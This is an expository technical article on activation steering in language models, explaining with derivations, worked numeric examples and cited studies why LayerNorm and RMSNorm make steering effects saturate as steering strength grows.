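# Saturation of steering effects under pre-norm LayerNorm and RMSNorm

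## What are steering vectors and normalization layers?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a vector to its activations (the lists of numbers it computes between input and output), which shifts the text toward some concept or habit, such as cheerfulness or a greater readiness to refuse. The vector is multiplied by a number that sets the steering strength. In most current models, the effect can't keep growing with this number, because normalization layers rescale the activations before the rest of the network uses them. Once the added vector is much longer than the original activation, lengthening it further barely changes what later layers receive. This shrinking of the change per extra unit of strength is called saturation.

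If that number is too small, the behaviour never appears, and if it is too large, the output becomes incoherent. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) work out some of the theory in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, where they write that choosing the number "remains largely heuristic".

### One token's path through the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For the last token of the prompt "The dessert was", the model first looks up an embedding, which is a list of $d$ numbers. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, $d$ is 1,600. Each layer then adds its output to this vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream, written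 here as $h$.

The additions come from a stack of blocks, and each block holds two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from the streams of other tokens, so that "was" can pick up something about dessert. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. In the design that most current models share, called pre-norm, one block computes

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$$

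$$h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h'))$$

In the first line, a normalization layer makes a rescaled copy of $h$, attention computes an output from the copy, and the block adds that output to $h$ itself. (Attention also uses the normalized vectors of other tokens, which this shorthand omits.) Nothing rescales the stream itself, so it can grow as the additions accumulate. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) plots the length of the activations at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and describes the growth as exponential. The original 2017 transformer normalized the sum instead, a design now called post-norm. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), pre-norm became the standard because post-norm models suffer from exploding gradients, which make training unstable.

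After the last block, the $L$-th, comes one more normalization layer and then the unembedding, a matrix $W$ with one row per vocabulary token:

$$\text{logits} = W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)$$

Each logit is a score for one possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A model with $L$ blocks uses the stream in $2L+1$ places, and a normalization layer comes before each one. Llama 2 7B has 32 blocks, so it has 65 such places.

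Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their analysis because it merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". That simplification was reasonable for their purpose, but the scaling is central to steering because adding a vector with a large norm to the residual stream changes the scale factor.

### RMSNorm and LayerNorm

Two formulas account for nearly all the normalization layers in language models. LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

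$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b_i,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_j h_j,\quad \sigma^2=\frac1d\sum_j (h_j-\mu)^2$$

RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j h_j^2+\epsilon}}$$

The model learns the gain $g$ and the bias $b$ in training, with one value of each per coordinate, and both stay fixed afterwards. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The formulas in the two original papers omit it, but implementations include it, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives $10^{-6}$ as an example value.

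Take the four-number vector $h = (9, 1, 3, 3)$, with every gain set to 1, every bias to 0, and $\epsilon$ ignored.

- For RMSNorm, the squares are 81, 1, 9 and 9. Their mean is 25, so the root mean square is 5, and the output is $(1.8,\ 0.2,\ 0.6,\ 0.6)$.
- For LayerNorm, the mean is 4, which leaves $(5, -3, -1, -1)$. The squares of these average to 9, so the standard deviation is 3, and the output is about $(1.67,\ -1,\ -0.33,\ -0.33)$.

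The LayerNorm and RMSNorm outputs look quite different only because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. If a vector's coordinates already average to zero, the two formulas give the same result, apart from LayerNorm's bias.

Doubling the input to $(18, 2, 6, 6)$ doubles the root mean square to 10 and the standard deviation to 6, so both outputs stay the same. Multiplying the input by any other positive number also leaves them unchanged. Both outputs have length 2, which is $\sqrt{4}$, and in general the length before gain and bias is $\sqrt{d}$ for any input. In Vu and Nguyen's geometric description, RMSNorm places the activation on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, and the gain then stretches that sphere into a fixed ellipsoid. Changing the input can therefore only move the output along this ellipsoid.

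The constant $\epsilon$ makes the invariance slightly inexact, but the error matters only for very small inputs. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the divisor in the RMSNorm example becomes 5.0000001 instead of 5. If the vector were about ten thousand times smaller, $\epsilon$ would cut the output to less than half of its value without $\epsilon$. Strong steering produces large activations, so $\epsilon$ can mostly be ignored.

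Networks use normalization layers because steady activation sizes make training faster and more stable. RMSNorm gives much the same benefit with less computation, and running times were 7% to 64% shorter in Zhang and Sennrich's experiments. They dropped LayerNorm's mean subtraction because they suspected that LayerNorm worked because of its invariance to scale, and that its invariance to shifts was unnecessary. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use RMSNorm, so they keep the scale invariance that limits steering.

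### The steering vector

The usual recipe for a steering vector needs two sets of prompts or texts, a set $P$ that shows the behaviour and a set $N$ that does not. The experimenter runs both through the model, records the residual stream at one chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} h(n)$$

Whatever the two sets have in common should roughly cancel, and what remains should point from "without the behaviour" to "with it". Steering is then the update

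$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

at that layer, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the behaviour.

An early version, Activation Addition, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took the difference between the activations on two prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over many pairs to reduce the noise. The prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, which stands for the behaviour in one prompt and its opposite in the other. They recorded the activations at that letter. With the sycophancy vector at a multiplier of 2, Llama 2 7B Chat called an all-dessert diet "a great idea", and at −2 it recommended a balanced diet.

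Even over a small range of steering strengths, the effect varies a lot between behaviours. For corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), Panickssery and colleagues found that the average probability Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the answer matching the behaviour rose from 0.45 at $\alpha=-1$ to 0.57 unsteered and 0.83 at $\alpha=+1$. For sycophancy, steering in either direction lowered the probability, from 0.63 unsteered to 0.56 at $\alpha=-1$ and 0.60 at $\alpha=+1$.

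Most experimenters add the vector in the middle of the network. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and got the largest effects at layer 13 of the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of the 13B model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds it at layer 40, which leaves the second half of the network to act on the change. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds it about two-thirds of the way through.

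Researchers agree less about which tokens to steer. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every position after the user's prompt, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues added it at every position of the prompt itself. The experiments in *Steering Awareness* steer only the last prompt token. The choice matters because later tokens attend to earlier ones. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) points out that steering a prompt token therefore also affects the tokens after it. Later tokens can still pick up ordinary information from any earlier tokens left unsteered, however large $\alpha$ gets.

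One nuisance in comparing results is that $\alpha$ has no fixed meaning across papers. The vector in *From Behavior to Mechanism* has length 1, while *Steering Awareness* deliberately keeps whatever length the subtraction produced. Suppose the stream has length 100 at the chosen layer. With a unit vector, $\alpha = 8$ adds something 8% as long as the stream. With a raw difference of length 20, the same $\alpha = 8$ adds something 160% as long. Since the stream grows with depth, even the same vector at the same $\alpha$ is a weaker push in a late layer than in an early one. A more comparable quantity is the relative strength,

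$$\rho = \frac{\alpha\,|v|}{|h|}$$

for positive $\alpha$, which is 0.08 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

The steering update adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream before the next normalization layer. Later blocks only add to the stream, so $\alpha v$ stays in the sum through to the unembedding unless a sublayer adds its negative. Every later component receives the stream after normalization, either as $\mathrm{Norm}(h + \alpha v)$ or as the same expression with the outputs of intervening sublayers added to the sum. When $\rho$ is large, $\mathrm{Norm}(h + \alpha v)$ depends almost entirely on the direction of $v$.

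### Three things "saturation" can mean

When someone reports that the effect of steering stops growing, they may have any of three observations in mind.

One concerns only the activations and involves no judge or generated text. The next sublayer receives almost identical normalized activations at $\alpha = 100$ and $\alpha = 200$. This geometric limit follows from the formulas above.

Saturation can also appear in a behavioural score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each steering strength and used a second model, Gemma 3 12B, to judge whether the target concept was present in each completion. They call the share of yes answers the concept probability. It can't exceed 1, and any score with an upper limit must eventually level off, whatever happens inside the network. Their theoretical model has no normalization layer, and its logits, $W(h+\alpha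 v)$, grow linearly with $\alpha$ without limit, but the probability of the target concept still follows an S-shaped curve that flattens at the top.

The softmax alone can produce the flattening. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens whose logits start equal, and each unit of $\alpha$ widens the gap between them by 1. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 increases the favoured token's probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds only about 0.004, even though the logit gap grows by the same amount. A flat behavioural curve on its own is therefore poor evidence that normalization had any effect.

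The last observation is that the text stops making sense, so more steering is no longer useful. This can happen while the concept score is still rising, so it is distinct from a ceiling in the score, though the two are easily confused. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), a difference-of-means vector in a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model gets a concept score of 0.50 at factor 0.2 and 0.82 at factor 0.4. Over the same step, a combined score for fluency and instruction-following drops from 1.01 to 0.25. By factor 4, the combined score has fallen to 0.04, but the concept score is still rising because the judge detects concept-related words in the incoherent output.

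Other experiments found a different relationship between steering strength and its effects. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that the expression of a trait typically rises, peaks at low to moderate strength and then declines, while coherence and relevance fall steadily toward zero. A minority of traits, mostly matters of formatting and style, do better with stronger steering. For text outputs in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), fluency holds up until about 0.4 of the strength range and then collapses. The concept rate peaks at the same point. For images, quality declines only gently over the whole range, and the concept rate keeps rising.

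Of these three, normalization certainly explains the geometric limit. It may also explain the ceiling in behavioural scores, but that has at least one other possible cause, the softmax. The cause of incoherence is less clear. In all of these text experiments, the concept or trait score keeps changing, up or down, while quality collapses. That could not happen if the steered activations had already stopped changing, so the breakdown must at least begin while extra strength still changes them, before the geometric limit takes full effect.

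## Why does a very large added vector stop changing what the next layer reads?

Adding $\alpha v$ changes the residual stream in proportion to $\alpha$. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on Columbia University's computer science website, argues that later sublayers respond non-linearly, mostly because of the normalization and the non-linear function inside the MLP. For a single layer, the effect of normalization can be calculated exactly from the relative strength $\rho$, the angle between $h$ and $v$, and the gain.

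### The limit for one RMSNorm

The mean square of $h$ is $|h|^2/d$, so with $\epsilon$ ignored, RMSNorm has a compact form:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt d\,\frac{h}{|h|}\odot g$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Now replace $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $\alpha|v|$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h+\alpha v) = \sqrt d\,\frac{\frac{h}{\alpha|v|}+\frac{v}{|v|}}{\left|\frac{h}{\alpha|v|}+\frac{v}{|v|}\right|}\odot g \;\longrightarrow\; \sqrt d\,\frac{v}{|v|}\odot g$$

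As $\alpha$ grows, the term containing $h$ shrinks to zero, leaving a limit that depends on neither $h$ nor $\alpha$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive this limit as a step in a proof about whole transformers. They also show that as $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity, the output tends to the same vector with its sign reversed. LayerNorm has the same kind of limit, with the mean subtracted from $v$ first.

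To illustrate the limit, we can steer the earlier vector $h=(9,1,3,3)$ with $v=(3,3,-9,-1)$, setting all gains to 1. The two vectors are at right angles and both have length 10, so $\alpha=\rho$ here.

| $\alpha$ | $h+\alpha v$ | RMSNorm output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (9, 1, 3, 3) | (1.80, 0.20, 0.60, 0.60) |
| 1 | (12, 4, −6, 2) | (1.70, 0.57, −0.85, 0.28) |
| 10 | (39, 31, −87, −7) | (0.78, 0.62, −1.73, −0.14) |
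| 100 | (309, 301, −897, −97) | (0.62, 0.60, −1.79, −0.19) |
| 200 | (609, 601, −1797, −197) | (0.61, 0.60, −1.80, −0.20) |
| limit | | (0.60, 0.60, −1.80, −0.20) |

The step from 0 to 1 changes the third coordinate of the output by 1.45. The step from 100 to 200 adds a hundred times as much to the stream but changes no coordinate by more than 0.01.

The ellipsoid from the previous section explains why the output has nowhere else to go. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, write it as an equation that every LayerNorm output $z$ satisfies:

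$$\sum_i \left(\frac{z_i-b_i}{g_i}\right)^2 = d$$

For RMSNorm, the bias $b$ is zero. In the example, the surface is a sphere of radius 2, and every output in the table has length 2 (up to rounding).

Before the gain is applied, an added vector can therefore only turn the activation from $h$ toward $v$, in the plane that contains both, and never past $v$. Vu and Nguyen treat vector addition as a restricted rotation, always by less than 180 degrees. If $h$ and $v$ start at right angles, the rotation is less than 90 degrees.

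Normalization discards the activation's length, but this seems to lose little information about concepts. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from an activation, across seven language models and four concept datasets. Probes trained on normalized activations performed nearly as well as those trained on the raw ones, while probes trained only on the length stayed near chance.

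### What extra strength gains and what it costs

Suppose that $h$ and $v$ are at right angles, and write $\hat h$ and $\hat v$ for the same vectors scaled to length 1. The steered stream is $|h|(\hat h+\rho\hat v)$, which has length $|h|\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$. Before the gain, the normalized activation is therefore

$$\sqrt d\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}\,\hat v+\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}\,\hat h\right)$$

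The coefficient of $\hat v$ is the steered share and the coefficient of $\hat h$ is the original share. They are cosines, so their squares add up to 1.

| $\rho$ | Steered share | Original share | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 27° |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 63° |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 72° |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 79° |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 84° |

The lengths of the added vector and the activation matter only through their ratio $\rho$. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets $\rho$ directly, scaling the added vector in proportion to the length of each token's activation. Its experiments vary $\rho$ from 0 to 1, so a vector perpendicular to the activation turns it by at most 45 degrees.

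The steered share approaches its limit much faster than the original share does. For large $\rho$, the steered share is about $1-1/(2\rho^2)$, while the original share is about $1/\rho$. By $\rho=3$, the steered share has reached 95% of its maximum. Increasing $\rho$ to 10 adds only about 0.05 to the steered share but reduces the original share from 0.32 to 0.10.

At relative strength $\rho$, a small gain in steered share reduces the original share by $\rho$ times as much. The loss equals the gain at $\rho=1$, is three times the gain at $\rho=3$, and is ten times the gain at $\rho=10$. Beyond roughly $\rho=3$, more strength mainly erases context, although the curve is smooth and has no threshold there.

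"Context" here means everything in $h$. For the prompt "The dessert was", that includes grammar, position and whatever the attention sublayers have brought in about dessert. The next sublayer first multiplies the normalized activation by a weight matrix, so any signal at right angles to $v$ arrives scaled down by the original share. At $\rho=3$, a signal that would have size 1 without steering arrives with size 0.32, so an MLP neuron that needs an input of 0.5 to switch on would stay off. Losing context this way could plausibly contribute to incoherent text, although the formula doesn't show how much loss a model tolerates.

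### When the activation already points partly along the vector

Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, but steering vectors come from the model's own activations and are not random. If $h$ already has cosine $c$ with $v$, the cosine after steering is

$$\frac{c+\rho}{\sqrt{1+2c\rho+\rho^2}}$$

When $c=0$, this is the steered share from the table. The starting angle matters much less for strong steering than for weak steering. At $\rho=0.5$, the result is 0.76 for $c=0.5$ and exactly 0 for $c=-0.5$. At $\rho=3$, the same values of $c$ give 0.97 and 0.94.

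The coefficient of $\hat h$ is now $1/\sqrt{1+2c\rho+\rho^2}$, which can exceed 1 when the added vector opposes something already in the activation, for instance when an experimenter subtracts $v$ to suppress a behaviour that the activation expresses. The subtraction first shortens the activation, so RMSNorm divides by a smaller number and everything else in the activation comes out larger.

Take $h=(9,1,3,3)$ once more and subtract along the first coordinate, with which $h$ has a cosine of 0.9.

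- Before any subtraction, the output is (1.80, 0.20, 0.60, 0.60).
- Subtracting 9 leaves (0, 1, 3, 3). The length falls from 10 to about 4.4 and the output becomes (0, 0.46, 1.38, 1.38), so the other three coordinates are 2.3 times as large as before, although nobody touched them.
- Subtracting 18 gives (−9, 1, 3, 3). The length is back to 10, and the other three coordinates return to their starting values.
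- Subtracting 90 gives (−81, 1, 3, 3), with output (−2.00, 0.02, 0.07, 0.07). This is close to the usual limit, with the sign reversed.

The amplification peaks at $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, when the added vector exactly cancels the component along $v$. A cosine of 0.9 is extreme. With a cosine of 0.3, the peak increase is only about 5%.

Small changes of this kind can still matter for the output, and the best evidence comes from work on ablation, in which researchers remove one component's output to see what the component was doing. The arithmetic is the same as for subtracting a steering vector. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) and found that the correct token's logit often fell by less than the head had contributed. Part of the reason was the final normalization.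 Let $S$ and $S'$ be its divisors before and after the removal, and let $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ be the change in the head's direct contribution to the logit. If no other component reacts, then

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. Rescaling raises the logit by 0.30, and losing the head's contribution lowers it by 0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution, because the 2% increase applies to the whole logit.

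Rushing and Nanda measured the divisor for one head in Pythia-160M, a small research model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. They picked this head because it shows the effect well, so these percentages are not typical. They estimate more broadly that normalization accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. Pythia uses LayerNorm, but they note the mechanism is the same for RMSNorm.

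The amplification is also indiscriminate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components, which take over when the main ones are removed, by measuring which components grow after an ablation. In GPT-2 small, freezing every normalization divisor at its value before the ablation raised the score for identifying the backups from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect. The backups were therefore not an artifact of the rescaling, which had also been inflating unrelated components.

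### The exact form of diminishing returns

Differentiating the steered share for the right-angled case gives the benefit of each further unit of $\rho$:

$$\frac{d}{d\rho}\,\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}=\frac{1}{(1+\rho^2)^{3/2}}$$

The derivative of the steered share with respect to $\rho$ is 1 at $\rho=0$, 0.35 at $\rho=1$, 0.032 at $\rho=3$ and 0.001 at $\rho=10$. A small increase in $\rho$ near zero therefore raises the steered share about a thousand times as much as the same increase at $\rho=10$.

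The power of 3/2 comes from multiplying three factors of $1/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$. First, RMSNorm divides by a longer length, so anything added has less effect. Second, most of the new push lies along the activation's current direction, where it adds length that the normalization removes, so only the perpendicular part turns the activation. Third, once the activation points nearly along $v$, turning it further mostly removes $h$ and adds little $v$.

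For a general starting cosine $c$, the derivative becomes $(1-c^2)/(1+2c\rho+\rho^2)^{3/2}$. If $c$ is negative, the derivative rises before it falls. With $c=-0.8$, it rises from 0.36 at $\rho=0$ to 1.67 at $\rho=0.8$, where the added vector exactly cancels the activation's component opposing $v$, and then falls. Geometry alone can therefore produce an S-shaped curve, as the softmax can. The initial rise is slight unless the activation strongly opposes $v$. With $c=-0.3$, the derivative rises only from 0.91 to 1.05.

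*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) contains a more general theorem, which covers a small change to the activation in any direction. The resulting change in the RMSNorm output is at most

$$\frac{\max_i |g_i|}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}$$

times as large, where $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ is the root mean square, including $\epsilon$. After strong steering, the relevant root mean square is that of the steered stream, which grows roughly in proportion to $\rho$. Whatever else joins the stream at that token therefore has less influence too, including a second steering vector. A push at right angles to both $h$ and $v$ loses influence only as $1/\rho$, however, so it remains far more effective than more of the same vector.

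The theorem's original purpose was to explain gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in an activation. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) checked the predicted $1/\mathrm{rms}$ dependence in a model with 51 million parameters. They removed large coordinates one at a time and multiplied the gradient by the root mean square. The product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as the theorem suggests. But removing even the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the experiment covers a much narrower range than strong steering does.

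### How the gain tilts the limit

If all gains are equal, the limiting output points along $v$. In real models, the gains differ between coordinates, so the limit points along $v\odot g$, which is $v$ with each coordinate multiplied by its gain.

In the running example, lower the gain of the third coordinate to 0.5 and leave the others at 1. The limit changes from (0.6, 0.6, −1.8, −0.2) to (0.6, 0.6, −0.9, −0.2). That is a tilt of about 18 degrees, and the length falls from 2 to 1.25. The unsteered output changes much less, from length 2 to 1.93, because $h$ has little of its length in the third coordinate. At $\rho=1$, the steered part after the gain is therefore only 0.65 times as long as the original part, even though the two were equal before it. In general the gain multiplies the relative strength by

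$$\frac{|\hat v\odot g|}{|\hat h\odot g|}$$

A vector concentrated in low-gain coordinates needs a larger $\alpha$ to have the same effect. The gain still can't remove the limit, because it is a fixed multiplier applied after the division. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) omits the gain from its formulas because a weight matrix follows every RMSNorm and can absorb it. But each normalization layer has its own gain, so the same steering vector has a different limiting direction at each one.

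Before applying the gain, RMSNorm gives every token's activation the same length, $\sqrt d$. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the RMSNorm before the MLP at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B gives a much longer output for the first token of the text than for the others. The difference must come from the gain, and they found that the first token's output is unusually concentrated on the coordinates with the largest gains. The MLP then amplifies this token further, until a few of its coordinates are enormous.

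### Massive activations as a natural case

Those enormous coordinates are an example of massive activations, in which a handful of coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size at a few positions, usually the first token or a delimiter such as a full stop. In the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues tested, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced them when placed first. One or two early sublayers usually write the huge values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and late sublayers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, sublayer 62 of 64 cancels them.

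In between, the huge coordinates act much like a steering vector that the model itself adds, because their ratios to one another are nearly fixed and so define a nearly fixed direction. If a single coordinate has size $A$ and the squares of all the others sum to $E$, RMSNorm shrinks the others by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1+A^2/E}$. This factor equals the original share with $\rho=A/\sqrt E$. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) analyses this attenuation in video generators and finds that it takes the same form in LayerNorm and RMSNorm.

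In a high-dimensional stream, a single coordinate must be very large to dominate the others. If a stream has 4,096 coordinates with a typical size of 1, the ordinary coordinates together have length 64. One coordinate of size 100 then gives $\rho\approx1.6$ and leaves the rest at 54% of their former size after normalization. A coordinate of about 1,000 gives $\rho\approx16$ and cuts the rest to 6%. By the same formula, the largest coordinate in McClendon and colleagues' small model was not dominant on its own, because a 5% change in the root mean square corresponds to $\rho$ of only about 0.3.

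If the single-layer limit is right, different tokens with massive activations should look almost identical after normalization. Sun and colleagues observed this in Llama 2 7B. The tokens' activations point in various directions before the early sublayer that writes the huge values, and their pairwise cosine similarities approach 1.0 after it. Shi and colleagues found the same stability in Qwen3-4B, both across inputs from different tasks and from layer to layer. They explain that the gain doesn't undo this because so much of the activation sits in a few coordinates that the gain mostly rescales those coordinates.

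The evidence is less clear on what happens when a massive activation grows even larger. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Removing weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275. The measured sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 33.8%, even though massive activations help to create attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention whatever their content. Sun and colleagues interpret this as evidence that further growth contributes less and less once the normalized vector is nearly constant. That is consistent with the limit, but the model without weight decay was also slightly worse at predicting text, and its sinks may have weakened for that reason.

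Another experiment tested the mechanism more directly by replacing normalization with DynamicTanh, a bounded function that treats each coordinate separately, so one huge coordinate can't shrink the others. The largest activation in that model was only 153, but the model still developed attention sinks, with a sink ratio of 61.0%, so they must have formed another way. This suggests that huge values are useful to a model largely because normalization turns them into a near-constant vector.

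The first token's direction is nearly constant, which may hurt the model's performance. Shi and colleagues masked some of the high-gain coordinates in the input to attention, which lets this direction vary more. With the mask, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B improved on all five benchmarks in their comparison, by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. These gains are small, and the mask changes more than this one direction, so they are only weak evidence that the lost context was useful.

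Massive activations also mean that one steering vector can saturate some tokens and barely affect others in the same prompt. Suppose an experimenter adds the same $\alpha v$ everywhere, at right angles to every activation. At an ordinary token whose activation has length 64, the vector reaches $\rho=3$ and turns the activation by 72 degrees. A first token whose activation has a coordinate of 1,000 is about 16 times as long, so the same vector has $\rho\approx0.19$ there and turns it by only 11 degrees. Scaling the vector to the length of each token's activation, as in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, makes the first token turn as far as the rest.

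## What does LayerNorm's mean subtraction remove from a steering vector?

GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia use LayerNorm, whose mean subtraction removes the steering vector's component along the all-ones vector at every steering strength. In practice, that component is usually tiny. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean.

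### Mean subtraction as a projection

Let $\mathbf 1$ be the uniform vector whose coordinates all equal 1. The mean of $h$ is $\mathbf 1^\top h/d$, so subtracting it from every coordinate is the same as multiplying $h$ by the matrix

$$P = I-\frac1d\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $P$ is a projection: it removes the component of $h$ along the uniform vector and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, described LayerNorm as this projection followed by scaling to length $\sqrt d$. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, add that the gain and bias can't restore what the projection deletes. Each token has its own mean, while the gain and bias are the same for all tokens.

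The projection is linear, so $P(h+\alpha v)=Ph+\alpha Pv$, and the standard deviation of the coordinates of $h$ is $|Ph|/\sqrt d$. LayerNorm therefore amounts to RMSNorm applied to $Ph$, plus a bias:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h+\alpha v)=\sqrt d\,\frac{Ph+\alpha Pv}{|Ph+\alpha Pv|}\odot g+b\;\longrightarrow\;\sqrt d\,\frac{Pv}{|Pv|}\odot g+b$$

The formulas for the steered share and the original share carry over once $Ph$ and $Pv$ replace $h$ and $v$. The relative strength that counts is now

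$$\frac{\alpha\,|Pv|}{|Ph|}$$

If $v$ is a multiple of the uniform vector, $Pv$ is zero and steering has no effect at any value of $\alpha$. The theorem by Taimeskhanov and colleagues on a transformer's output at large $\alpha$ therefore requires $Pv$ to be nonzero at every token position when the model uses LayerNorm. For RMSNorm, the theorem requires only that $v$ be nonzero.

Any steering vector that isn't exactly uniform meets the condition, even if it is nearly uniform. For example, mean subtraction reduces $(100, 101, 99, 100)$ to the projection $(0, 1, -1, 0)$, and the normalized activation still approaches that direction as $\alpha$ grows. But the projection is about 140 times shorter than the original vector, so $\alpha$ must be about 140 times as large as it would need to be for a zero-mean vector of the same original length.

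### A four-number example

Take $v=(3,1,1,1)$, with all gains 1 and all biases 0. Its mean is 1.5.

| | RMSNorm | LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Vector that gets rescaled | (3, 1, 1, 1) | (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Squared length | 12 | 3 |
| Limit for large $\alpha$ | (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |

In this example, LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes 75% of the steering vector's squared length, which halves its length. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so it removes nothing. As steering strength grows, the two normalized outputs approach limits that point 60 degrees apart. The first coordinate is the same in both limits, but the other three have opposite signs.

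The relative strength falls by less than half if mean subtraction also shortens the activation. The earlier activation $h=(9,1,3,3)$ has length 10, and its projection $(5,-3,-1,-1)$ has length 6. At $\alpha=10$, the relative strength is 3.46 under RMSNorm and 2.89 under LayerNorm, a drop of 17%.

LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes a fraction of a vector's squared length equal to the square of the vector's mean divided by the mean of its squared entries. In this example, the fraction is $2.25/3=0.75$.

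### How much real vectors lose

The loss is normally far smaller than it is in four dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, the uniform direction is one of $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and the squared components of a vector along them add up to its squared length. A random vector favours none of these directions, so on average $1/d$ of its squared length lies along the uniform one. That is 25% for $d=4$, but 0.06% for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600 coordinates, and 0.02% for a model with 4,096. A vector with a single nonzero coordinate loses exactly $1/d$ of its squared length, so mean subtraction removes almost nothing from a massive activation in models this large.

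Activations aren't random, so this needs checking in real models. Gupta and colleagues ran one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between each activation and the uniform vector, before and after each normalization layer. Mean subtraction removes nothing from an activation at 90 degrees to the uniform vector. The table gives their pre-normalization averages across layers, and the last column is an estimate from the mean and spread of the angles.

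| Model | Normalization | Angle to the uniform vector (mean ± standard deviation) | Share of squared length along it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 101.48° ± 3.20° | 4% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 89.63° ± 1.84° | 0.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 89.88° ± 1.84° | 0.1% |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 88.74° ± 1.68° | 0.1% |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 89.27° ± 1.58° | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | RMSNorm | 89.47° ± 0.15° | 0.01% |
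| Llama 3 8B | RMSNorm | 90.01° ± 0.15° | under 0.001% |

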